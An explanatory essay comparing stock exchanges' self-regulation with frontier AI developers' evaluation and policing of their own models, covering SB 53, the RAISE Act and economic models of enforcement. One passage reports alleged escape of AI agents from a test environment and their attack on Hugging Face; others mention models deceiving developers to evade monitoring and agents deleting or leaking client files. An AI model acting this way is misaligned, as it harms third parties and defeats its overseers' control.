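# Conflicts of Interest When AI Developers Evaluate and Police Their Own Products

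## What does it mean for an exchange or an AI developer to police itself?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models for danger and decide whether the results allow a release. Once a model is on sale, they also police its users, for instance by closing the account of someone who has used it to break into computers. Both jobs carry a conflict of interest, because the company that must judge the model or enforce the rules gains or loses by the outcome. A bad test result can delay a product, and the developer loses revenue when it closes a paying customer's account.

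Stock and derivatives exchanges have worked under a similar arrangement for much longer. An exchange makes money when firms trade on it, and in the United States it is also the front-line regulator of those firms. Exchanges differ from AI developers in important ways, above all in law, but they have a long record of scandals, enforcement data and reforms, which AI developers have barely begun to build.

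### What an exchange sells and what it polices

An exchange brings buyers and sellers of securities together and charges nearly everyone involved. *Stock Exchanges at the Crossroads* (Fleckner, 2006) lists the usual sources of income. Companies pay fees to list their securities on the exchange. Brokers and dealers, who are the exchange's "members", pay for access and for each transaction. The exchange also sells data on the prices and volumes of completed trades and the quotes at which traders currently offer to buy or sell. The fines it imposes are also income.

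Exchanges police much the same activities that they make money from. They check their members' finances, sales practices and staff qualifications, watch trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and remove listed companies that no longer meet their standards. They can fine members or expel them permanently. Fleckner notes that exchanges conduct their surveillance using the same trade records that they sell.

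An exchange has to run a trading system, but a separate body could do the policing. The US Congress has considered this option more than once.

### Why Congress left the first line to private bodies

Traders founded the American exchanges for their own convenience and ran them much like clubs, with house rules and penalties for members who broke them. The public lost patience with this arrangement after the crash of 1929, and in 1934 congressional hearings exposed the New York Stock Exchange's failures to investigate manipulation. Congress responded that year with the Securities Exchange Act, which created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required exchanges to register with it as self-regulatory organizations (SROs). An SRO is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its market or industry, in the US under a government agency's supervision. The exchanges therefore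 continued to police their own members, even though the hearings had shown that the New York Stock Exchange, the largest of them, did this badly.

In 1938 the Maloney Act extended the model to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. A voluntary association had tried to organize them but signed up only 1,700 of about 6,000. The act gave such associations legal standing, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a forerunner of FINRA, today's industry regulator, registered under it.

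The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) explains why Congress chose self-regulation. The first reason was cost. In 1938, legislators expected that direct regulation would require "a pronounced expansion" of the SEC, with more branch offices and much more public money. They also thought trading practices were so complex that people with firsthand knowledge of them should write and enforce the rules. Finally, a private body could hold its members to ethical standards stricter than the law's, such as "just and equitable principles of trade".

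When Congress revisited the question in 1975, it conceded that SROs had not always met expectations. It kept the system, citing the "sheer ineffectiveness" of policing the whole industry directly, but tightened the supervision. Roberta Karmel, a law professor and former SEC commissioner, writes in *Demutualization* (2000) that the agency gained the power to approve and initiate SRO rules and a larger part in discipline, and that statute for the first time set requirements for who sits on an exchange's board. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which Congress created in 1974, likewise deferred to futures exchanges' own rulemaking.

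Fleckner also presents a less flattering account of self-regulation, giving weight to tradition and the objections of market participants, and citing Onnig Dombalagian, who called it the product of "historical accident and political expediency". The two accounts are compatible, since a lobby can want something that is also cheap and practical. But the official case for self-regulation always assumed a supervisor. When the SEC studied the exchanges in 1961–63, after scandals at the American Stock Exchange, it concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members and that their policing falters unless the SEC keeps up the pressure.

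### From members' clubs to shareholder companies

In a traditional "mutual" exchange, the brokers and dealers were the main customers, the owners and usually the managers. They had little reason to charge high fees, because they would have been paying themselves. The conflict of interest was in discipline, because the exchange's disciplinary staff answered to the people they were supposed to discipline.

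Demutualization is the conversion of such an exchange into a company owned by shareholders. Stockholm converted first, in 1993. Helsinki, Copenhagen, Amsterdam, Milan and Sydney followed within five years, and in a 2003 survey that Fleckner cites, 42 of 85 exchanges had converted. US exchanges were late to convert; the SEC approved the Philadelphia and Pacific conversions in 2004. The pressure to convert came mainly from electronic trading networks, which were taking business from exchanges that had been local monopolies. Exchange managers wanted outside capital and quicker decisions than a membership vote allowed.

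When exchanges converted from members' clubs to shareholder-owned companies, the members they policed became customers instead of owners, and customers can take their orders elsewhere. The exchanges also gained owners who wanted a profit, which the clubs had not had. In 2004 the SEC worried that an exchange might underfund its regulatory staff or, conversely, use discipline to raise revenue from firms it would rather be rid of. It asked commenters whether regulation, a "cost center", could be expected to resist pressure from the departments that bring in business.

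Conversion does not clearly make policing worse overall. Selling shares to outsiders can weaken the control of the traders who used to judge one another, and Karmel lists resolving conflicts between exchanges and their members as a possible motive for converting. But she also points out that the old owners gave their time and talent to making self-regulation work. Fleckner doubts that a listed exchange would become lenient in general, because investors' trust is its main asset and losing it would be bad for business. He sees a narrower danger, that the exchange will be too lenient with itself and too severe with its competitors.

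### The developer's two roles

A frontier developer does two things that roughly correspond to an exchange's policing. One is safety evaluation, in which the developer tests what harm a model could do or enable, or how well its safeguards hold, to help decide whether to release it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, requires a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capability, tests models against them, applies safeguards according to the results, and reviews all of this as part of the decision to deploy. The developer gives this description in its safety framework and summarizes the tests in a report released with each model, usually called a system card.

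A dispute from September 2026 illustrates how much outsiders rely on the developer's word. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model. Emily Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing new models without publishing these assessments. If that is right, outsiders could not tell what the assessments had found or whether they supported the release.

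The other role is misuse enforcement, which means detecting and responding to breaches of the developer's usage rules. Suppose a paying customer keeps asking a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's computer network. The customer may be a security tester the hospital has hired, or an extortionist. The developer can ask for proof, warn the customer, block the requests, close the account or call the police. Every option except doing nothing takes staff time and may lose the developer a subscription.

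Misuse enforcement fairly closely resembles an exchange's discipline of its members. Safety evaluation is less like the vetting of companies for listing, because an exchange ordinarily vets other people's companies, while a developer vets its own product. A better parallel is an exchange that lists its own shares, as Stockholm's and Australia's did after converting, and then has to apply its listing rules to itself. Fleckner thought that case awkward enough to propose that self-listed exchanges also be required to list on another exchange.

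### Four conflicts

The most familiar conflict is with revenue. The SEC's figures for the National Stock Exchange suggest that this conflict grows as more revenue comes from one member. A single member supplied about 29% of the exchange's transaction charges in 2002 and about 47% in 2003, so expelling it would have removed nearly half of that income. An AI developer faces the same pressure when a very large customer breaks its usage rules, and a related pressure when an evaluation could delay a launch.

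An exchange has a conflict of interest when it regulates an affiliate, meaning a firm that controls it, is under its control, or shares an owner with it. In 2001 the Pacific Exchange proposed to move its stock trading to Archipelago, a company it partly owned. Archipelago's subsidiary Wave Securities would be a broker and a member of the exchange. The SEC recognized that the exchange might give Wave faster execution or better information than other brokers got. It allowed the plan on conditions, including that another SRO take primary responsibility for examining Wave. An AI developer faces an equivalent conflict when a suspicious account belongs to one of its major investors or to a company in which it holds a stake.

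An organization that polices its rivals has the opposite bias, towards severity. Around 2000, SEC rules in practice forced independent electronic trading networks to post their best prices for Nasdaq stocks on Nasdaq, a competing market that belonged to their regulator, the NASD. Before letting Nasdaq launch a new trading system, the SEC required the NASD to provide another place to post those prices. AI developers sell access to their models to software companies, some of which build competing products. If a developer suspended one of these companies for breaking a rule, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it acted to enforce the rule or to remove a competitor.

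The last conflict arises when the operator has to police its own conduct. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed safeguards for its experiments, that it missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI was both running and monitoring the experiment, and was in the best position to decide what counted as a warning sign. Enforcing rules against customer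 misuse would not have helped, because no customer had broken a rule.

### Whose rules are they?

The main legal difference between an exchange and an AI developer is that a US exchange has a statutory duty to enforce federal securities law and its own rules against its members. It needs the SEC's approval to change those rules, and the SEC can take action against an exchange that neglects its duty. A developer mostly writes its own rules, and it can interpret and rewrite them itself.

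Two state laws have begun to narrow the gap. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, particularly since the amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model.

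| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts enough to believe, that one has occurred |
| Deadline if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
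| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The duty to comply is the important change, because it lets a state enforce what was a voluntary promise. The developer still chooses what to promise. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Legislators also dropped an earlier version's requirement for yearly independent audits, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. A developer that finds its framework too demanding may change it without anyone's approval, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Letting developers set their own commitments arguably rewards vague drafting, since vague commitments are harder to breach.

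Misuse enforcement gets even less attention. Developers must publish their general restrictions on how people may use a model, but neither law requires them to catch or ban users who break those restrictions unless their own frameworks commit them to it. The reporting duty also has gaps. Loss of control over a model counts in itself as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, the incident must meet another criterion, such as the model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether its own incident qualifies.

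The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to owe it. New York originally set the fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but cut both by 90%. It added a penalty of $1,000 a day for large developers that fail to file a disclosure statement with the new office, whose running costs those developers must pay. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI urged the state in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed.

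Supervising AI developers as the SEC supervises exchanges also requires staff, and the states are only beginning to hire them. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Nicholas Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit two months later, about six weeks before the law takes effect.

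## When does a profit-seeking operator gain from enforcing its own rules?

State supervisors of AI are still hiring, so for now developers police themselves largely to the extent that they think it benefits them. Economists and law professors have worked out in some detail when an exchange would expect to gain from enforcing its own rules. An exchange loses money and customers when it catches cheats, but also when it becomes known for tolerating them. Which loss is larger depends on what customers can observe and on whether the cheats' victims are customers.

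### Customers who can leave

The case for trusting an exchange to enforce its own rules rests on investors' ability to trade elsewhere. Mahoney, a law professor, argued in *The Exchange as Regulator* (1997) that competing exchanges have strong incentives to offer the protections investors value, and would probably regulate markets better than government agencies do.

*Markets as Monitors* (Pritchard 1999) argues that a stock exchange has an incentive to police one kind of fraud, in which a company's managers lie about its prospects and so distort its share price. Investors who fear trading at a false price trade less. The dealers who quote prices protect themselves by widening the gap between what they pay and what they charge, which discourages still more trading. Brokers then lose commissions, and their seats on the exchange lose value. In 1999 those brokers in effect owned the exchange,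 so the people in charge of it would bear the loss.

An exchange can have reason to police fraud even if only some investors notice it. Large institutions trade in big blocks of shares, which made up almost half of trading on the New York Stock Exchange in 1998. They suffer most from distorted prices and have the expertise to compare exchanges. Pritchard trusted pressure from these investors enough to propose that exchanges punish such fraud in place of shareholders' class actions. He did not expect for-profit ownership to weaken the incentive, because an exchange's revenue would still depend on trading and listings.

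Mahoney, in a line Pritchard quotes, likened exchanges to bakers, who make the bread people want out of self-interest. But people can taste bread, while an investor cannot easily tell how often an exchange checks its brokers. Marcel Kahan, another law professor, made a related objection in 1997. An exchange looks best when the public believes that "no violations of its rules occur", and catching a cheat undermines that belief even if the exchange punishes him. If a violation would probably stay hidden, the exchange has much less reason to look for it.

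Pritchard replied that serious fraud is hard to hide, because the share price collapses or the auditor resigns, and that the SEC would embarrass an exchange by finding violations the exchange had ignored. His first point covers only violations that come to light anyway. His second is a substantial concession, because it makes the exchange's reputation depend on a public enforcer. After studying three scandals in US markets, Christie and Thompson (2006) similarly concluded in *Wall Street Scandals* that regulation or litigation was often necessary to correct the incentives.

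An exchange's reputation may also be worth less than it was. *The New, Post-Reputation Wall Street*, a book chapter on stock exchanges, argues that a listing on a major exchange used to be a seal of approval, whereas exchanges now compete to carry out trades. *Relational Enforcement of Stock Exchange Rules* (Min and Jin, 2021) reports that Nasdaq still warned its shareholders in 2020 that failing to regulate its markets fairly could harm its reputation and bring SEC scrutiny. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves in court, so they are weak evidence of what an exchange would spend to avoid the harm. The paper also found that exchanges rarely expel companies for breaking governance rules.

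### Why members go easy on one another

Suppose a broker sells a share for a customer who cannot see the sale price. The broker can report a lower price and keep the difference. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) can deter this by investigating some of the low reports and fining brokers who lied. The customer can also promise the broker a bonus for reporting a high price, large enough that lying is not worth the risk. The more often the SRO investigates, the smaller this bonus has to be.

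*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that sets the investigation rate and fines to benefit its members, who are brokers. Customers pay brokers bonuses to keep them honest, and the bonuses must be larger when investigations are rare, so the SRO investigates less often than customers would choose. Competition does not eliminate this extra income, because customers know that a broker who offered to work for a smaller bonus would have a reason to lie. Rare investigations therefore give competing brokers some of the market power of a cartel. The SRO still investigates sometimes because customers would otherwise take their money elsewhere.

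The outcome changes if a government agency can also investigate. The agency acts for customers, and its investigations cost more than the SRO's. It sees the SRO's investigation rate before deciding whether to add investigations of its own. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) quantify the effect in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*. In their main case, an SRO with no agency behind it investigates 32% of low reports and earns 17 points for its members. If an agency saw this rate, it would add its own investigations at four times the SRO's cost, and the members' earnings would fall to 10. If the SRO instead investigates 67%, the rate the agency would choose acting alone, the agency doesn't investigate and the members earn 11. The SRO therefore chooses the higher rate, which leaves its members one point better off.

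Van Koten and Ortmann also had people play this game in a Prague laboratory for ten rounds, half as SROs and half as agencies. In the last few rounds, 50–60% of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with the 11% expected if they had chosen at random. The SRO players, who had to think a move ahead, made most of the mistakes. All players could read the payoffs off a chart, so the experiment tests whether people can follow the logic. It has little bearing on whether a real agency would have the money and the will to step in.

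The threat also works only if the agency knows how strict the SRO is. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, changed the model so that the SRO announces an investigation rate but may carry out a lower one, which the agency can discover only afterwards. In this version, the SRO does not investigate and leaves all investigations to the more expensive agency. Van Koten proposes a fairly light remedy, in which a supervisor checks whether the SRO investigates at the rate it announced and penalizes it if not.

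Investigations by a self-regulatory organization (SRO) can even leave customers worse off. In a later model, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty found that an SRO's investigations can take the place of the penalty a broker suffers when customers stop trusting him, to the brokers' advantage.

### Why shareholders may be stricter than members

Shareholders who do not trade on the exchange have no interest in the brokers' bonuses. In *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, Reiffen and Robe (2008) built on the 2005 model to examine how this affects enforcement. Both economists worked at the CFTC, which had publicly asked whether for-profit exchanges might be lenient about violations. They concluded that a for-profit exchange would spend at least as much on enforcement as a member-owned one, and usually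 more.

In an invented example, a share sells for $100 or $110 with equal probability. A broker who lies gains $10 and has another $10 of his own, so he can be fined at most $20. An investigation costs $2. Customers will trade on the exchange only if they expect to keep at least $102 on average after paying its fee.

Let p be the share of low reports that the exchange investigates. A broker who lies about a $110 sale expects to gain $10 − $20p, so the customer must offer him a bonus of that size to report honestly. Before the exchange's fee, the customer then keeps $100 from a bad sale and $100 + $20p from a good one.

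A member-owned exchange wants the bonus to be as large as possible, so it sets p as low as customers will tolerate. Its fee just covers its investigations. With L for the low price, U for the customer's minimum, F for the maximum fine, q for the chance of a high price and c for the cost of an investigation, that gives:

p = (U − L) / (qF − (1 − q)c) = 2 / (10 − 1), or about 22%.

A for-profit exchange earns its money from the fee, and it can charge customers more if they pay brokers less. It therefore raises p until the bonus disappears. With H for the high price:

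p = (H − L) / F = 10 / 20, or 50%.

| Average per trade, unless noted | Member-owned | For-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of low reports investigated | 22% | 50% |
| Broker's bonus on a $110 sale | $5.56 | $0 |
| Cost of investigations | $0.22 | $0.50 |
| Exchange's fee | $0.22 | $3.00 |
| Customer's income after the fee | $102 | $102 |

In Reiffen and Robe's terms, the members' exchange relies on carrots and the shareholders' exchange on sticks. As the last line of the table shows, customers are no better off under the stricter regime, because the exchange collects the brokers' former bonuses through its fee. Owners and brokers together also earn less than before, because the extra investigations cost money. Reiffen and Robe accept this and infer that exchanges must convert for other reasons.

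The difference in strictness between for-profit and member-owned exchanges can be small. In the paper's numerical example, the for-profit exchange investigates 49% of low reports and the member-owned one 48%. The difference is clearer when some brokers have less to lose than others. A member-owned exchange will then sometimes tolerate lying by its poorer members where a for-profit exchange would eliminate it.

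Reiffen and Robe modeled only rules on how brokers treat their customers, so their result doesn't cover price manipulation, insider trading or the standards for listed companies. They also assumed that customers understand the brokers' temptation to lie and can see how strict the exchange is. They admit that customers may not be able to see the investigation rate in practice, and that an exchange could secretly cut it once customers have settled their terms. A members' exchange has more to gain from doing this, because its owners keep the proceeds of the lying as well as the savings on enforcement. Shareholders would gain only the savings, and customers might notice the smaller enforcement budget in the annual report. Reiffen and Robe suggest that governments check how much a for-profit exchange budgets for enforcement and how much it then spends.

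### When the victims are strangers

In both models the broker cheats a customer of the exchange, so the exchange loses trade when its enforcement is lax. Reiffen and Robe note that other rules can work differently. An exchange that stamps out manipulation may benefit rival exchanges, which pay none of the cost. Economists call an effect on people outside a transaction an externality. Harm can also fall on outsiders, and an operator that counts only its own losses will then do too little to prevent it.

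A simple illustration, again with invented figures, shows how much this matters. A rule-breaking account brings an operator $1.0 million. Finding and closing it would cost $0.2 million, and leaving it open would do $5 million of harm. Closing the account therefore costs the operator $1.2 million in all. If the operator bears a share s of the harm, through lost business, compensation or damage to its name, then closing the account pays when:

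s × $5 million > $1.2 million, which means when s is above 24%.

Suppose an account does $5 million of harm, and closing it would prevent that harm but cost the operator $1.2 million. Suppose also that the victims are the operator's own customers, who complain, demand refunds and leave, so the operator bears 40% of the harm, or $2 million. Closing the account then leaves the operator $0.8 million better off. If the victims are strangers, the operator might bear only 5% of the harm, or $0.25 million, and closing the account would leave it $0.95 million worse off. In that case, a self-interested operator leaves the account open unless it expects a penalty of more than $0.95 million for doing so.

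An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Even if leaving this account open broke California's SB 53, a single maximum fine of $1 million would make closing it more profitable only if the developer thought its chance of paying was above 95%.

The calculation assumes that closing the account prevents all of the harm. If the user can do half the damage anyway with a competitor's product, the threshold doubles to 48%, and the operator that bears 40% no longer acts. Larger harms lower the threshold. An operator that bears only 5% would still gain from enforcement once the expected harm passed $24 million. A developer that takes disasters seriously in advance and has enough to lose therefore has a reason to prevent them, even when others would bear most of the harm.

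### Do the assumptions hold for AI developers?

Customers of an AI developer can judge a model's answers within minutes, but the quality of its safety testing is much harder to judge. A test may find nothing dangerous because the model is safe or because the testers did not try very hard, and the system card can read much the same in either case. Customers also have no obvious way to learn how many abusive accounts the developer missed. Kahan's objection therefore applies with some force: a developer that looks harder for misuse may well report more of it and appear less safe than one that looks less.

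Leaving an AI developer is easier, at least for individuals, who can cancel one subscription and start another. A business that has built its software around one AI model has to rewrite and retest it. But the models of exchanges also assume that customers leave because enforcement is too lax, whereas an AI developer's customers may leave because it is too strict. For example, a security tester hired by a hospital makes requests that look much like an extortionist's. If the developer blocks those requests, the tester may try a more permissive competitor, since the tester gains little when the developer stops extortionists elsewhere. Competition can then push a developer towards leniency even though its customers are honest and well informed.

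The victims are sometimes the developer's customers and sometimes not. If an AI agent deletes a client's files or leaks its documents, the client suffers directly, and the developer is in roughly the position of the operator that bears 40%. If an extortionist uses a model to help attack a hospital's network, the hospital may have no dealings with the developer. OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face in its role as a customer either. The severe dangers that safety evaluations look for, such as help with a weapon that could kill many people, would fall overwhelmingly on strangers. Developers are therefore likely to police themselves best where customers get hurt, but evidence is needed to establish how they behave when enforcement costs them money.

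Reiffen and Robe's result is even less reassuring about safety evaluation. Their for-profit exchange is strict because the brokers keep the income from dishonesty, and its shareholders can capture that income by stopping the dishonesty. When a developer tests its own model, the income at risk is its own launch revenue, so its shareholders have no one else's profits to capture. In this respect the developer is closer to a member-owned exchange, even though it has outside shareholders.

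The new state laws also mostly lack the government threat in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, which requires an agency that would apply its own standard if the private body fell short. SB 53 lets developers set their own standards, so a developer with a weak framework has little government action to pre-empt. The law does more to address the problem van Koten identified, because it makes published frameworks enforceable. But van Koten's SRO became strict under such checks because it still had a capable agency to keep out, and it is not clear that a developer under SB 53 has one.

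### What could discipline a developer anyway

The best argument that self-interest leads developers to enforce their own rules probably rests on business customers. A bank or law firm that buys access for thousands of employees resembles the institutional investors in Pritchard's argument. It is a repeat buyer with expert staff, it can ask to see test results before signing, and the developer loses a lot of revenue if it leaves. Such customers care mainly about their own data and systems, but some of the work done to protect them also protects other people. An agent that ignores its instructions causes trouble for the company paying for it and can endanger others, so the developer has a commercial reason to test for that fault. The interests of business customers and the public overlap less when the danger comes from a model that correctly follows a criminal's instructions.

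A developer's reputation among people who aren't its customers can also matter, since they vote and legislators read the news. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack is what we would expect if a public incident harms the developer even when the victim is an outsider. It also fits DeMarzo and colleagues' model, in which a private body accepts more enforcement to avoid something it would like less. We can't tell from the request alone which motive was at work. And when a developer's carelessness discredits the whole industry, its competitors share the damage, which weakens its reason to be careful.

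Liability works more directly, by making the operator pay for harm to strangers. In the illustration above, an operator that bears 5% of the harm would close the account if victims could expect to recover another 20% of their losses in court, because the operator would then bear 25%. Exchanges have begun to face this pressure. In December 2017 a federal appeals court allowed investors to proceed with a class action against several of them. Yadav (2019) opens *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets* with this ruling and argues for holding exchanges liable. California's suit against OpenAI may show how far courts will go in holding AI developers liable. Victims of misuse would typically also have to prove that the model's help made a difference to what a criminal did.

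Liability is also limited by what the offender can pay. In Reiffen and Robe's model, no fine can exceed the broker's illicit gain plus everything else he owns, so if the exchange tolerates any lying, it is the poorer brokers who lie. Even rich companies face the same limit. A developer worth $100 billion would lose no more from a disaster that caused $1 trillion in damage than from one that caused $100 billion.

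## Do exchanges run for profit enforce their rules less?

In Reiffen and Robe's model, an exchange with outside shareholders polices its brokers at least as strictly as one owned by its members. This is hard to check against real exchanges because nobody knows how many violations go undetected. An exchange that brings ten cases in a year has caught half the violations if its members committed twenty, but only a tenth if they committed a hundred. If the number of cases falls, the exchange may have stopped looking, or its members may be behaving better because it is looking harder.

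Researchers therefore have to estimate enforcement intensity, meaning how much effort goes into detecting violations and how severely the exchange punishes those it finds, from indirect signs such as staff, budgets, cases and fines. These signs can point in different directions. The Los Angeles Times' *For NYSE Unit, It's Get Tough or Get Out*, from 2005, gives figures for the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE):

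| | Employees | Budget | Fines | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 598 | not available | $13 million | 231 |
| 2004 | 656 | $258 million | $26 million | 195 |
| 2005 (to August) | 680 | $273 million | $13 million | 94 |

Between 2003 and 2004, the NYSE's enforcement actions fell by 16%, while its staff grew by 10% and fines doubled. The exchange therefore looks more lenient when judged by the number of cases but stricter when judged by total fines. Total fines are also an unreliable measure, since a single penalty against Morgan Stanley made up half of the 2004 total. NYSE officials attributed the drop in cases partly to one long investigation that had occupied their staff.

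### What happens to listed companies that break the rules

The most detailed recent data are about companies whose shares trade on an exchange. These companies must meet numerical minimums (such as a share price of at least $1), file their financial reports on time, and follow corporate governance rules. For example, most of their directors must be independent, meaning roughly that they have no ties to the company that could sway their judgment. When an exchange notifies a company that it has broken one of these rules, federal law requires the company to disclose the notice.

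Min and Jin collected every such disclosure from 2019, a total of 838 after removing duplicates. Their term for these, "enforcement actions," is too broad. In 239 of them, a company was leaving or changing exchanges by choice, often because of a merger. Another 73 were about events such as a return to compliance or an extension of the time allowed to achieve it. In the remaining 526, an exchange told a company that it had broken a rule or would be delisted (removed from the exchange).

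| Rule broken | Notices of noncompliance | Delisting notices |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical minimums | 295 | 84 |
| Deadlines for financial reports | 54 | 10 |
| Corporate governance | 60 | 1 |
| Other, such as unpaid fees or bankruptcy | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 409 | 117 |

Almost three-quarters of the cases concerned numerical minimums, which an exchange can check from market data and published accounts. Companies are also arguably least to blame for these violations, since a share price can fall below $1 in a general slump. Governance violations are harder to detect from outside. In 37 of the 61 governance cases, the company reported itself, so the exchanges detected at most 24 on their own, among thousands of listed companies.

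The exchanges were also slow to punish. They can fine brokers, but their only formal sanctions against a listed company are a public reprimand and delisting. They issued three reprimands in 2019, all to companies that had sold large blocks of new shares without the required shareholder vote. A company that breaks a rule usually gets a "cure period" to fix the problem, by default 18 months at the NYSE and typically 180 days at Nasdaq. The exchange can often extend it. Min and Jin estimate that only about a quarter of companies that receive a notice reach the delisting stage. Of the 117 that reached it in 2019, 41 stayed listed.

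USA Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed company, shows how long delisting can take. It missed the deadline for its annual report in the autumn of 2018. Nasdaq gave it until March 2019, and an appeal panel then extended the deadline to September. Meanwhile, the company filed another report late and failed to hold its annual meeting. Nasdaq delisted it in February 2020, sixteen months after the first notice.

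### Why companies comply anyway

Min and Jin found no violations of the governance rules when they examined the boards of the S&P 1500, an index of companies that make up about 90% of the US stock market by value. Ten companies lacked a majority of independent directors, but each was exempt because it had a controlling shareholder. Min and Jin had expected companies to ignore the rules because the risk of punishment was so low.

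Min and Jin explain this combination of lax enforcement and careful compliance as "relational enforcement". A company and its exchange expect to deal with each other for many years. The company knows that its share price may one day fall below the minimum, and that the exchange will then have some discretion over whether to give it another chance. It follows the rules and admits small lapses now to build goodwill for that time. The exchange relies on conversation and keeps the threat of delisting in reserve, because expelling a company over a minor breach would cost it fees and hurt the shareholders that the rules protect. Admitting a breach also carries fairly little legal risk, because courts generally don't let investors sue over breaches of exchange rules.

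This account is plausible, but the compliance data give it only modest support. Independent directors already held most board seats at US companies before the exchanges required it in 2003, so many companies would probably have complied without any enforcement. Securities law also requires companies to state each year which directors are independent, and investors' advisers monitor these statements. The rules on board committees are a better test because they changed companies' practice more. Expedia, the travel company, set up a nominating committee the day it lost its exemption, although it could have taken longer.

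The data also cannot reveal hidden violations. Anyone can count the directors a company calls independent, but one of them may have an undisclosed business deal with the company. The board decides who is independent largely from what the directors report, and the exchange relies on the board. Min and Jin acknowledge that companies may obey the rules that outsiders can check and ignore the others.

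Figures from 2019 also cannot show whether the profit motive made the exchanges lenient. Nasdaq and the NYSE both had outside shareholders by then, so the data included no member-owned exchange to compare them with.

### The NYSE before it had shareholders

The NYSE belonged to its members until 2006, so its earlier record gives some idea of how a member-owned exchange behaved. In *Down and Out in the Stock Market*, Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio (2008) studied companies that the NYSE removed in 2002. In a 2004 draft, Macey and colleagues counted how long 40 of these companies had been below the minimum share price before the exchange removed them. The delay was one trading day for Mutual Risk Management, 154 trading days (more than seven months) for Bethlehem Steel, and more than 215 for Asia Pacific Wire & Cable. Delays after bankruptcy varied even more. The NYSE removed Global Crossing, a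 telecommunications company, the day after it filed for bankruptcy, but Owens Corning, a building materials company, went on trading for over two years after filing.

The rules may explain part of this variation, because they gave a company six months to recover if its only failing was a low share price. Macey and colleagues thought the exchange was simply ambivalent about enforcing its own standards. They also checked whether it gave larger companies more time, as it would if it were protecting its best customers. It did not in this small sample, where large companies spent an average of 49 trading days in violation and the rest about 48.

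Slow delisting is not necessarily bad for investors. The shares in the study closed at an average of $0.95 on their last day at the NYSE and $0.48 on their first day in the Pink Sheets, a virtually unregulated market where most of them ended up. The gap between buying and selling prices, as a percentage of the share price, roughly tripled. Macey and colleagues therefore proposed that companies in temporary trouble stay on the exchange with a warning mark beside their names. If they are right, an exchange that delists fewer companies may serve investors better, and the number of delistings is a poor measure of how well it enforces its rules.

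The NYSE's policing of brokers and traders is harder to defend. In April 2005 the SEC rebuked the exchange for failing to stop trading abuses on its own floor between 1999 and 2003, and found that its surveillance staff "routinely ignored scores of likely violations". Susan Merrill, who took over as head of enforcement in 2004, told the Los Angeles Times that the exchange's earlier cases had been smaller and "not as scary" as the SEC's. They were mostly against individual stockbrokers. Critics said the exchange had been preoccupied with competing against Nasdaq under its former chairman, Richard Grasso, who disputed that regulation had been a low priority.

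The NYSE had no outside shareholders in those years, so the profit motive that came with conversion cannot explain its laxity. It did have other commercial motives, since its members made money from trading and it was competing for business. Enforcement also varied a good deal among organizations without outside shareholders. In 2004 the nonprofit NASD brought about 59 enforcement actions per 100 regulatory employees, compared with about 30 at the NYSE. The NASD was not necessarily twice as strict, because the two bodies policed different firms and had different mixes of cases. But differences this large would make it hard to detect the effect of ownership by comparing a few exchanges.

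### Comparing exchanges before and after conversion

A good test would track enforcement staff, budgets and cases at many exchanges before and after they became for-profit, and compare them with similar exchanges that did not convert. No published study appears to do this, and none isolates the effect of ownership on enforcement. The NYSE on its own would be a poor test because it converted just after a scandal had forced it to spend more on regulation, and a year later much of its policing of brokers moved to FINRA.

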